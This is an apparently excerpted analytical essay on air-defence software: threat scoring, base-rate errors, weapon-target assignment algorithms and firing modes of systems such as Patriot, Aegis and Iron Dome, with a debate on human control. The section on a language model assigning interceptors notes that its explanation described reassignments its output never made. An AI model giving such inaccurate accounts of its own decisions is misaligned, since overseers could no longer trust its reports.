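Fuzzy scoring replaces the sharp limits with degrees. In this example, urgency falls steadily from 1 at 60 seconds to 0 at 360 seconds, and aim falls from 1 for a direct course to 0 for a miss of 5 km. The score is the lower of the two, so the missile gets 0.50, the drone 0.40 and the airliner 0.20. This order is better, but it depends on the chosen limits. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) uses expert rules that rate slow, high-flying objects as low threats unless they have a known combat role. Slow attack drones could easily fall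 into that category. The paper is only an illustration, since it also lists a subsonic attack aircraft as flying at two and a half times the speed of sound.

Bayesian scoring starts from how common hostile tracks are, then adjusts for each observation. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, built such a system because it can handle imperfect observations. For the three tracks, suppose that a hostile object is 50 times as likely as a civil one to be silent, 30 times as likely to fly low and slow, 2,000 times as likely to fly very low and very fast, and one fiftieth as likely to climb like an airliner. The last two columns multiply the starting odds by these ratios, treating the observations as independent.

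| Track | Rule | Fuzzy score | Probability hostile: 500 hostile, 5 civil tracks | Probability hostile: 1 hostile, 10,000 civil tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drone | Medium | 0.40 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| B: missile | High | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| C: airliner | High | 0.20 | 99% | 0.01% |

The airliner's silence and climb cancel out, leaving only the starting odds, so on the night of the raid the software would put the probability that it was hostile at 99 per cent. Hammond raises the related problem that a Bayesian network can't distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. The evidential networks he prefers can leave part of the belief unassigned, as Bhutia and colleagues do, but they require more complicated mathematics.

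The ranking also has to reflect how important each threatened site is. Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 design multiplies each track's score against a site by that site's priority, then adds up the results for each track. If the power station has priority 0.7 and the missile is instead heading for a warehouse with priority 0.3, the drone gets 0.28 and the missile 0.15, so the drone moves to the top. The design runs simple warning flags, scores like these and a probability model side by side. The probability model multiplies the chances of an attack, a hit and serious damage, but it needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits, so an operator who lacks that knowledge can switch it off.

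Newer proposals change how the weights are set more than which factors are weighted. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) gives three sensor channels weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30, gives context a weight of 0.10, and adjusts the weights after confirmed incidents. A drone that registers fully on all three channels scores 0.90 before context is added, which is enough for the highest alert level. If the channels mainly measure whether a drone is present, a crop-spraying drone in plain view would also trigger that alert. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains software by trial and error to choose targets so as to minimise total damage. This avoids hand-picked weights, but the simulated attackers follow fixed paths and never adapt to the defence.

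### How the mix of traffic changes the errors

Suppose that software wrongly labels 1 per cent of civil tracks hostile and correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile ones. In a raid with 500 hostile and 5 civil tracks, it produces 495 correct hostile labels and an average of 0.05 wrong ones. In ordinary traffic, with one hostile track and 10,000 civil ones, it produces about one correct hostile label and 100 wrong ones. A crew using the same software can therefore trust nearly every hostile label during the raid but almost none in ordinary traffic.

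Even 0.05 means one civil aircraft wrongly labelled in every 20 such nights, which is tolerable only if there is another safeguard before firing. The 1 per cent rate may also be higher during a raid, because software that takes the starting odds into account, as in the Bayesian example, will label a larger share of the few civil aircraft hostile.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq came close to the second case. In its first 30 days, Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If each sortie had produced one track, a 1 per cent error rate would have meant 410 friendly tracks labelled hostile.

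To get down to 0.05 wrong labels among 10,000 civil tracks, the error rate would have to be five in a million. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600,000 consecutive error-free civil tracks, or 60 nights at 10,000 tracks a night. Each raid includes too few civil aircraft for raid data to supply that many tracks.

A second check can reduce mistakes with less effort. If a call to air traffic control catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the 100 wrong labels fall to one. But if the controller relies on the same missing transponder signal, the call may catch very few.

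### Decoys, odd flight paths and signs of trouble

A decoy that flies like track A gets track A's score under all three methods. Calling it hostile is correct, but the damage it could do depends on its warhead, which a radar cannot measure. Knowing what share of such drones are decoys doesn't help with the ranking, because applying that share lowers the expected damage of every similar track by the same proportion. Only evidence that differs between decoys and armed drones, such as a clear camera image, can separate them.

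Attackers can also exploit the assumption that a track will hold its course. A drone on course to miss the power station by 6 km scores zero for aim, but it can then turn and arrive in two minutes, or in 43 seconds if it is a jet. To counter this, Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 paper suggests assuming that every aircraft will turn towards the site as sharply as it can. In the fuzzy example, that raises the airliner's score from 0.20 to nearly 0.8, about level with the missile, so the method catches more feints but also ranks more innocent aircraft as threats.

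A supervisor can notice some failures without knowing what any one track really is. Pairs of tracks that keep the same spacing and turn together suggest a misaligned sensor, and labels that flip between "civil" and "hostile" suggest that the software is choosing between near-equal scores. A cluster of tracks labeled hostile that begins at an airport or follows an air route probably consists of airliners. The best check uses aircraft whose identity is known. If 20 friendly aircraft are flying and only 12 answer the IFF query, the fault is probably in the equipment or its codes, and another track's failure to answer is even weaker evidence than usual that it is hostile.

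Displays that show no tracks also need checking, because the sensors may have missed a drone. Test flights and reports from people on the ground can reveal these gaps in detection. NATO JALLC's *UAS Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection* (2026), a note from the alliance's lessons-learned centre, recommends frequent live and simulated exercises that test the sensors, the links between them and the operators. Exercises that include civil aircraft with missing transponder signals and late flight plans can also measure how often the system labels such aircraft hostile.

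## Assigning interceptors to targets

Once the tracks are in order of danger, the defence can't simply work down the list, because the best weapon may not reach the top target, and a second interceptor sent at that target may do less good than a first one sent at the next. Most research on weapon-target assignment still starts from the kind of model described by Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*. In today's notation, the aim is to choose the assignments xᵢⱼ that minimise

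Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where i numbers the weapons and j the targets. Vⱼ is the damage target j would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the kill probability of weapon i against target j. xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon can fire at only one target. For each target, Π multiplies together the chances that the weapons assigned to it miss, which gives the chance that the target survives. Σ then adds up the surviving value over all targets. The total is the expected loss, the average damage over many identical raids.

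### Why the best plan is hard to find

If each target could receive only one interceptor, assigning them would be like matching workers to jobs, which standard methods solve quickly. Allowing several interceptors per target makes the problem harder, because the benefit of each one then depends on the others. An interceptor with a kill probability of 0.7 saves 7 on average against a target worth 10, but a second one fired at the same target adds only 2.1.

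Checking every plan would take too long. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. For a long time, designers therefore settled for heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good plan. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile defence programme of the Reagan years, gives NP-completeness as its reason for using them. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many realistic cases are much easier to solve.

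### The greedy method and where it fails

The simplest heuristic assigns one interceptor at a time, each to the target where it saves the most expected value. It goes back to *On Optimum Target Assignments* (den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959). Suppose two targets are worth 10 and 6, and the defence has three interceptors with a kill probability of 0.7 against either. The first interceptor saves 7 at the larger target or 4.2 at the smaller, so it goes to the larger. The second would save only 2.1 there, so it goes to the smaller. The third saves 2.1 at the larger target or 1.26 at the smaller, so it goes to the larger. The expected loss is 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7, and no other assignment does better.

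The greedy method always finds the best plan when the interceptors are interchangeable like this, but in a layered defence they aren't. In the next example, each target is worth 10, and the table gives the kill probabilities.

| | Target 1: propeller drone | Target 2: cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1: guided missile | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon 2: interceptor drone | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy method sends the guided missile at the propeller drone, which saves 9. The interceptor drone's best remaining target is the cruise missile, where it saves 1 more, for a total of 10. Swapping the two weapons' targets saves 8 + 8 = 16. The greedy method does worse because it uses the guided missile, the only weapon effective against the cruise missile, on a target that the cheaper interceptor drone could have handled.

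The better plan keeps its advantage only if the kill probabilities are accurate. If cloud cuts the interceptor drone's chance against the propeller drone from 0.8 to 0.2, both plans save 10. If the chance falls to 0.1, the greedy plan saves 10 and the other saves 9. Software that finds the best plan using fair-weather probabilities can therefore do worse than a greedy rule in cloudy weather.

### Exact methods

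Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (2007). Bertsimas and Paskov present a newer method in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (2025). They treat each possible set of weapons against one target as a single package and calculate its expected loss in advance. This moves the multiplication of survival probabilities out of the optimization, which then picks one package per target without using any weapon twice.

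Twenty weapons can form over a million packages for each target, far too many to list. The software starts with a few and solves a version of the problem that allows fractions of a package. The solution gives each weapon a value that reflects how much the other targets need it. The software then looks for packages whose benefit exceeds the combined value of their weapons, adds them and solves again, until it finds no more. If fractions remain, it adds constraints that rule them out (the "cut") or splits the problem into cases (the "branch").

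In the example above, a price of 5 for the guided missile and 2 for the interceptor drone would produce the right plan. Against the propeller drone, the guided missile's saving of 9 falls to 4 after subtracting its price, while the interceptor drone's saving of 8 falls only to 6. The interceptor drone is therefore assigned to the propeller drone, which leaves the guided missile for the cruise missile.

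Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran this method on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Weapons | Targets | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | under 1 second |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.5 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | about 20 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 3 minutes |

Extra weapons can make the problem much harder, probably because they allow many more ways to assign several weapons to the same target. Still, the 515 drones and missiles that Russia launched on 20 November 2026 would be a small case even if they had all arrived at once. Pytlak and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the curved part of the formula with short straight lines. It took up to about two seconds on cases with several hundred weapons and targets. Engineers can add new constraints to it more easily,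 which may matter more than speed because real launchers have reload times and blocked directions of fire.

Interceptors that fly well can still let attackers through if they are poorly assigned. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 10 to 16 defending drones against 8 to 12 attackers that made evasive turns. When each defender chased the nearest attacker, the defence stopped 80 per cent of attackers on average but stopped all of them in only 15 per cent of trials, because several defenders often chased the same one. A rule that gave full credit for the first defender assigned to each attacker and a tenth of that for the second raised the share of perfect defences to 94.6 per cent. Planning against an opponent that manoeuvres intelligently raised it further to 96.8 per cent. The simulated attackers never reacted to the defenders, so the test may understate the value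 of such planning. It also assumed that defenders were faster than attackers and communicated perfectly.

### Shooting, looking and shooting again

In the static formula, the defence fires all its interceptors at once. If there is time for a second round, it can see the results of the first before firing again. In the example with targets worth 10 and 6, it could fire one interceptor at each and keep the third for a survivor. There is a 49 per cent chance that both shots hit and the third is not needed. This approach reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8.

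Finding the best sequence of shots means solving an equation of the form

Q(s) = min over X of E[Q(s′)]

The state s records which targets are still flying and which weapons remain. X is the set of shots fired now, s′ is the state afterwards, and E averages over the possible hits and misses. Q is the expected loss if the defence makes the best choices from then on. Thirty targets alone give over a billion possible combinations of survivors, so nobody solves this exactly for a large raid. In the method used by Pytlak and colleagues, the defence plans all remaining rounds as if nothing would change, fires only the first, looks at the results and plans again. The table compares one volley with three rounds. The ranges come from different assumptions about how kill probabilities change between rounds.

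| Weapons | Targets | Value surviving one volley | Value surviving three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269–1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694–4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478–3,531 |

With 400 weapons against 400 targets, about 40 targets survive either way, but after three rounds they are the less valuable ones. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, looking doesn't help, because every weapon has a fresh target anyway. The gain from looking therefore shrinks as the raid grows beyond the defence's stock, which is when the defence most needs it. The simulation also makes two optimistic assumptions, that every look is correct and that no new targets appear after the first round.

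### Holding missiles back

In that simulation, the defence has no reason to hold weapons back, so it fires all that remain in the last round if any target is left. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, discusses a version that adds a penalty b for each shot. The software then fires only when the shot would save more than b. In the three-interceptor example, a penalty of 2.5 means the third interceptor isn't fired, because it would save only 2.1.

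When missiles are scarce, the value a missile would probably save later is a better choice for b than its purchase price. If there is a 36 per cent chance that a target worth 10 will arrive before resupply and that nothing else could stop it, an unfired interceptor with a kill probability of 0.7 is worth about 2.5. Nobody knows that chance precisely, and the attacker can change it. A fixed reserve, such as eight missiles kept for ballistic attacks, is cruder but easier for a crew to understand.

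Some researchers have tried to let software learn this trade-off. Monti Callero built an early program that improved its allocation of missiles through practice in a simulated war and counted future losses as well as present ones. A neural-network approach from 2000 also decides how many interceptors to keep for later attacks. Pytlak and colleagues report that such methods need several hours of computing for cases of up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. A policy trained in advance can respond quickly during a raid but may respond badly to a raid unlike those it was trained on.

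### Assigning without a central computer

A single computer that assigns every weapon is easy to jam or destroy. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) lets the batteries bid for targets instead. Each battery works out how much each of its weapons could save and sends its list of bids to the others. Every battery then merges the lists and applies the same rule: accept the best bid, delete every other bid that involves the same weapon or target, and repeat until none are left. The accepted bids never share a target, so their savings add up exactly, and every battery arrives at the same plan. Another round of bidding can then assign a second weapon to a target or move weapons already assigned.

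In small simulated cases, this method came close to the best plan after one or two rounds of messages. Sending few messages also gives an enemy fewer radio signals to locate. The method still has some of the greedy method's weakness. With the guided missile and the interceptor drone, it would stop at the plan that saves 10, because reaching 16 requires reassigning both weapons at once and it reassigns only one at a time.

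It doesn't solve the problem of broken links either, since each battery waits for every other battery's bids before it decides. A time limit would end the wait, but batteries that had received different bids could then make different plans. Suppose two batteries with one interceptor each, again with a kill probability of 0.7, face the targets worth 10 and 6. If they can communicate, they take one target each and the expected loss is 4.8. If they can't, both fire at the larger target and the expected loss is 6.9. Assigning each battery its own sector in advance gives an expected loss of 4.8 if one target enters each sector, but 9 if both enter the same sector, because only one battery fires. The best fallback depends on where the attack comes from, so commanders should choose it and rehearse it before the links fail.

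### Letting a language model assign

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to assign interceptors to targets. The prompt listed distances, closing speeds, arrival times, threat levels and the priority of three defended sites. The model returned a target number for each interceptor in one to two seconds. Ordinary software checked the format and took over the assignment if the model kept making errors. In a simulation, ten interceptors stopped all ten targets, which flew straight.

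Standard methods did about as well as the language model, and the test doesn't show how much the model contributed. The model started with an assignment made by a standard method or at random, and was prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the first assignment was already good, the model could have succeeded by copying it. Much stronger models now exist, but the alternative is software that solves a 400-by-400 case in under a second.

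Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to set weights by hand, but the prompt still weights the options implicitly through priorities and instructions such as to prefer short distances. These implicit weights are harder to check. An engineer can calculate the effect of raising a site's value from 6 to 7, but not of changing "prefer" to "strongly prefer". The model's explanations may not help. In the paper's example of a possible reply, the explanation mentions reassigning two interceptors, but the list of targets is identical to the previous one. A language model might be more useful for turning an officer's instructions into proposed weights, which a person could check before a solver used them.

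### The judgments inside the numbers

Every method above depends on numbers that someone has to choose, and a small change in them can abruptly change the assignment. For example, two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, might be available to defend a power station valued at 10 and the town next to it. Both go to the power station if the town is valued at 2.9, but one goes to the town if it is valued at 3.1. An official who values the town at 2.9 may not realise that this leaves it undefended.

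A planner can also cap the chance that a given target survives, as Norkin does with a constraint. If the cap is 1 per cent for a missile heading for a nuclear plant, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, the defence needs four interceptors, since three leave a 2.7 per cent chance of survival. If the defence can check the result of each shot before firing the next, it will fire only about 1.4 of the four on average, but it still has to keep all four available. Someone also has to decide what the software should do when only three are left and it cannot meet the cap.

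The standard formula has no term for falling debris or for the chance that the target isn't hostile. Adding both gives the net benefit of a single shot as

h·p·V − d − (1 − h)·p·L − b

where h is the probability that the target is hostile, d the expected harm from debris, and L the loss if the shot destroys an innocent aircraft. Suppose that V is 10, p is 0.7, d is 2, b is 1 and L is 1,000. For a track that is 99.9 per cent likely to be hostile, the benefit is about 3.3, so the software would fire. At 99 per cent it is about −3.1, so it would hold. The airliner with the broken transponder scored 99 per cent in the Bayesian example. Without the terms for debris and innocent aircraft, the software would see a benefit of 6 in both cases and fire.

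Setting a threshold instead still implies a value for the aircraft. With the same numbers, a rule that allows fire at anything over 95 per cent makes sense only if L is at most about 104, or roughly ten times the value of the power station. Officials might well approve this rule even though few would approve that figure.

The harm from debris also depends on when the defence fires. A propeller drone flies 2 km in 40 seconds, perhaps from a suburb to open fields, so d may drop almost to zero if the crew waits. But waiting may leave the crew no time for a second attempt. Software that uses one value of d for the whole map can't account for this trade-off.

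### Approving the numbers in advance

If people choose the values, reserves and thresholds, they arguably control every shot that follows from them, even if nobody approves each shot. They can make these choices before an attack, with legal advice and after hearing from the towns affected. An officer with a few seconds per shot can't work out how many missiles to save for later attacks. Written numbers can also be inspected afterwards, which usually isn't possible with the reasons behind a hurried approval.

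The main objection is that people may approve weights without understanding the decisions they lead to, as with the town valued at 2.9. The weights also go out of date when a hospital moves its patients or a missile delivery fails to arrive. And when the system shoots down an aircraft it should not have, the person who approved the weights in advance can say they never chose to fire at it.

Simulation can answer much of the first objection. Before signing, the approver could see how the proposed numbers would have worked in recent raids, including which places would have had no interceptor and how many missiles would have remained. Solvers are fast enough to run hundreds of these trials in an afternoon. It would be useful to ask the approver to predict the results before seeing them, because someone who can't predict roughly what a change in the numbers will do isn't exercising much control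 by approving it.

With that preparation, advance approval can give real control over how the defence shares risk between places and between tonight and next week. It gives much weaker control over how the system judges whether a particular track is an airliner, because the approver can set L and the threshold, but h comes from the sensors during the attack. Identification therefore needs its own check, and approving the numbers should not count as approving it.

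## Choosing between manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

Someone has to decide beforehand whether the system may carry out the software's plan without human approval. Besides semi-automatic and automatic modes, some systems have a manual mode, in which an operator picks the target and fires. Many writers call any mode that requires human approval "manual", so a system described as having "manual and automatic modes" may have no manual mode in this sense.

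Rapier, a British missile system from the 1970s, came close to manual fire. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes how its radar distinguished friendly aircraft from others, and an operator then used a joystick to keep a telescope's crosshairs on the target. A computer steered the missile into the telescope's line of sight. This method makes good use of a trained operator's skill, but the operator must stay on one target until impact.

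Automatic fire is older than Rapier. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from a Stockholm peace research institute, traces it to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed during the Second World War. At least 89 countries now own automatic air defence systems. A 2021 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes American interest in automation first to the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic air attack, in which even one bomb getting through would have been too many.

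### Patriot

A small crew runs a Patriot battery from a control station. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of MIT course slides (Bertuccelli, 2004), one officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. The radar has already classified the object by then, and the officer adds what the radar can't supply, such as reports from other units and the rules of engagement.

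In semi-automatic mode, Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds for detection and reports from other sensors, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, including 40 seconds that do not depend on the officer.

The Iraqi ballistic missiles in Bertuccelli's slides flew for three to seven minutes, which would leave an operator time for one approval if the warning came early. But a battery can reach a ballistic missile only near the end of its flight, and several may arrive together. Hawley (2017) worked with the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, he considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

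In automatic mode, the operator can halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. Hawley criticizes the mode as mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators could influence an engagement without stopping it. An engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and a wasted interceptor would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

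When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it until Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003. After the first loss, commanders improvised a safeguard by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". This safeguard works only if everyone remembers that "ready" now means "fire". The second jet was shot down after an officer gave the "ready" order intending only to prepare.

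### Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, allows finer settings. The captain's team can enter doctrine statements, which are if-then rules such as "if a track is low, fast and closing on the ship, engage it". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for technical manuals, describes a similar function for entering doctrine to adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions. Depending on the class of track, the system can leave everything to the crew, prepare the shot and wait for approval, or fire on its own. A captain can therefore require approval for anything that might be an aircraft while letting the system engage sea-skimming missiles without it. According to SIPRI, Aegis crews reserve full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

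Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defense against missiles. Its software checks whether a detected object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is between two limits that the crew can change. None of these checks establishes whose object it is, and guns of this type seldom have identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment.

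The search radar picks up the target at ten miles, a second radar locks on at five, and the gun opens fire at about two. A target moving at 300 metres a second is roughly 54, 27 and 11 seconds from impact at those distances. An operator who starts paying attention when the radar locks on has about 16 seconds to stop the gun from firing. After firing, the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target and moves to the next.

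The land version, Centurion, protects bases against rockets, shells and mortar bombs. It engages only projectiles in the air, whereas the ship version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land. Bullets that miss would also fall to the ground, so the land version can fire rounds that destroy themselves in flight. Newer versions have cameras and control stations, which on land help operators identify and confirm incoming threats.

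### Iron Dome and Pantsir

Israel's Iron Dome defends towns against short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket and its software predicts where the rocket will land. If the predicted impact point is on open ground, the system recommends no shot. Suppose 100 rockets arrive, 60 of them bound for open ground, and the defence fires two interceptors at each rocket it engages. Ignoring the 60 cuts the number of interceptors from 200 to 80. Someone still has to choose a safety margin around each town, because a rocket predicted to land 200 metres outside may land inside, and a wider margin uses more interceptors.

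Accounts differ on who approves Iron Dome's shots. Watts and Bode cite a 2020 Pentagon report that the system always operates with a person in the loop, but also analysts who call it fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. Both could be partly right, because a crew may approve every interception the software recommends while nobody reviews the rockets it filters out.

Approval can also be very quick. In March 2018, Iron Dome fired interceptors at heavy machine-gun bullets from Gaza, which it had classified as a launch towards an Israeli community. The commander of Israel's air defences said his forces had "five seconds to decide". He blamed an over-sensitive system and denied that anyone had made an error. An operator can check in five seconds that the display looks normal, but can hardly find out whether the information on it is correct.

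Pantsir-S1, a Russian system with guns and missiles on one vehicle, has an automatic mode that runs from finding a target to engaging it. It reportedly responds in four to six seconds and can engage four targets at once. In 2018, Russian media described a new control system that would distribute targets among batteries, "bypassing the stage of analysis at command posts". If the description is accurate, the new system removes a human check above the crew and shortens the crew's own check. Much of this information comes from manufacturers and state media, which have reason to make the system look advanced.

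| System and mode | Who identifies | Who selects | Who approves | How a person stops it | Time to do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Radar classifies, officer checks | System proposes, officer decides | Officer, for each shot | Withholds approval or aborts the missile in flight | 10–60 seconds to verify |
| Patriot, automatic | System | System | Whoever sets the mode | Halts the engagement or aborts the missile in flight | No public figure |
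| Aegis, full automatic | System, by doctrine statements | System | Captain, through the statements | Orders the system to hold fire | Depends on the target's range |
| Phalanx, automatic | Nobody; the system checks only path and speed | System, most imminent threat first | Whoever sets the mode | Manual override | About 16 seconds from lock-on |
| Land Phalanx | System, with help from an operator's camera | System | Depends on the mode | Manual override | No public figure |
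| Iron Dome, semi-automatic | Software predicts the impact point | Software recommends which rockets to engage | Operator | Withholds approval | 5 seconds in the 2018 case |
| Pantsir-S1, automatic | System | System | Whoever sets the mode | No public account | 4–6 seconds from detection to firing |

The wars of 2025 and 2026 have added little public evidence about firing modes. The counts from JINSA and CSIS cover missiles, hits and interceptors, but they don't separate shots that a person approved from shots that a system fired by itself. American and Israeli crews probably used automatic fire at times, because many of the incoming weapons were ballistic missiles, against which Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is unavoidable, and Israel's Arrow system can run automatically in some circumstances. It is not known whether automatic fire stopped missiles that the crews would otherwise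 have missed.

### What a commander has to weigh

The type of threat determines how much time there is to respond and how much damage a missile or drone will do if it gets through. A sea-skimming missile leaves little time and can do a lot of damage, and both favour automatic fire. A propeller drone leaves minutes, which favours semi-automatic mode unless so many arrive that one officer has to approve a shot every few seconds.

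Automatic fire is riskier when more civil and friendly aircraft are nearby. Operators generally load the flight paths of these aircraft into the system and use them to draw zones where it may fire, but the zones go out of date quickly. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 75 km in five minutes, so even with a short delay in the data, it can be well inside a zone that was empty when operators drew it.

Poor communications make automatic fire both more useful and more dangerous. If approval has to come from a distant headquarters, a broken link leaves a semi-automatic battery unable to fire, but it also cuts off information about friendly aircraft. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down anti-tank missiles, reportedly shuts down when the unmanned vehicle carrying it loses contact with its operator. Shutting down would be a poor choice for a battery defending a city. A better fallback would be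 to fire automatically only at tracks that can't be aircraft, such as objects falling on a ballistic path, and let the local crew approve any other shots.

Identification matters least when a target's movement distinguishes it from crewed aircraft. No crewed aircraft flies like a ballistic missile, so a missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply adds little to the decision to fire, provided the track is real. A cruise missile can move much like a jet, and in that case the safety of giving permission to fire depends on how reliable the IFF equipment is.

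No mode prevents every mistake. In 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode while the ship was trying to defend a battleship. In 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. That gun was under manual control, and an officer gave the order to fire too early. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes also made the decision to fire when they shot down an airliner in 1988. Human approval is most valuable when the person has information the system lacks and enough time to use it.

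### A ship with one automatic sector

In the earlier example of a ship with 82 seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile, a crew that fired within 39 seconds had time for two attempts. Under the same assumptions, a system that fires within 11 seconds has time for three. The chance of stopping the missile is 70 per cent with one attempt, 91 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three.

Suppose the captain expects an attack from the north-east and permits automatic fire for the next 20 minutes. A track qualifies for automatic fire only if it lies between bearings of 30 and 75 degrees, flies below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, is on course to pass within 1 km of the ship, and gives no valid IFF reply. All other tracks stay in semi-automatic mode.

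| Track | Condition it fails | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from the north-east at 4 metres, 300 m/s | None | The system fires |
| Airliner from the north-east at 10,000 metres, 240 m/s | Height | No automatic fire |
| Friendly helicopter returning at 30 metres, 60 m/s | Speed | No automatic fire |
| Propeller drone from the north-east at 40 metres, 50 m/s | Speed | An officer decides, with about 14 minutes before impact |
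| Missile from the west at 4 metres, 300 m/s | Sector | An officer decides, with 39 seconds if there is to be a second attempt |
| Missile diving from 10,000 metres | Height | An officer decides |
| Friendly jet from the north-east at 40 metres, 250 m/s, flying at the ship with broken IFF | None | The system fires |

The firing conditions exclude airliners and helicopters, but no height or speed limit can distinguish a friendly jet from a missile. The captain therefore has to order friendly jets to stay out of the sector and confirm that their pilots received the order.

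The faster the crew, the less risk is worth taking with automatic fire. Compared with a crew that always manages two attempts, automatic fire stops about six more missiles in every hundred, or one in 16. If one friendly jet met the conditions for automatic fire for every 16 missiles, and nobody intervened, the ship would shoot down about as many jets as it prevented hits. Compared with a crew that manages only one attempt, the break-even point is one jet for every four missiles. A captain might accept a worse ratio, since a hit on the ship could kill many more people than the loss of a jet.

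The time limit matters too. If a friendly jet strays into the sector and meets every condition once in 100 hours on average, the chance of this happening while the permission is on is about 0.3 per cent over 20 minutes and 21 per cent over a whole day. Renewing the permission every 20 minutes all day carries the same total risk, unless the captain lets it lapse when the threat passes or checks the sector properly before each renewal.

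A weaving missile may keep dropping out of the automatic class, because each turn can swing its predicted path more than 1 km away from the ship. The captain could have the system treat a track as eligible for automatic fire for five seconds after it last met the conditions. This would keep the missile eligible, but it would also keep a friendly jet eligible for five seconds after it had turned away.

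### Whether human control has eroded

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that decades of automatic air defence have lowered the standard for human control over weapons in general. They draw on their catalogue of 28 systems and on several mistaken shootdowns. In their account, each upgrade automates another task, and the operator gradually goes from controlling the engagement to watching it. The operator's remaining role is small but very hard to perform well. They also argue that armed forces come to regard this as normal without openly deciding that it should be, and that their practice then weakens United Nations talks on a rule requiring "meaningful human control".

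Many of the close-in weapons in the catalogue respond in about six seconds, which leaves an operator almost no time to veto an engagement. These figures support the claim that operators have little control, but they are weaker evidence that control has declined, because a response time describes a system at one moment. Operators of close-in weapons may never have had much control. Phalanx could already fire automatically when the US Navy first deployed it in 1980, and SIPRI finds that the operating principle of such systems has hardly changed since the Mark 56.

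Patriot is a better example of erosion, since the Army first told crews to avoid automatic mode and later relied on it. But Patriot and several other systems also suggest that human control can recover. After the second loss in 2003, by which time three airmen had died, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place. Some upgrades have also given operators more information, such as the cameras on Phalanx and a thermal camera for Finland's Crotale missile systems. Outside air defence, prospective buyers of a South Korean sentry gun asked for safeguards against mistakes, and according to its maker all current users require a person to approve each shot.

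The main reply to Bode and Watts is that setting criteria in advance is itself a form of control. On this view, the captain who chose the sector, the height and the 20 minutes exercised more judgement than an operator could in 11 seconds. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay under meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them.

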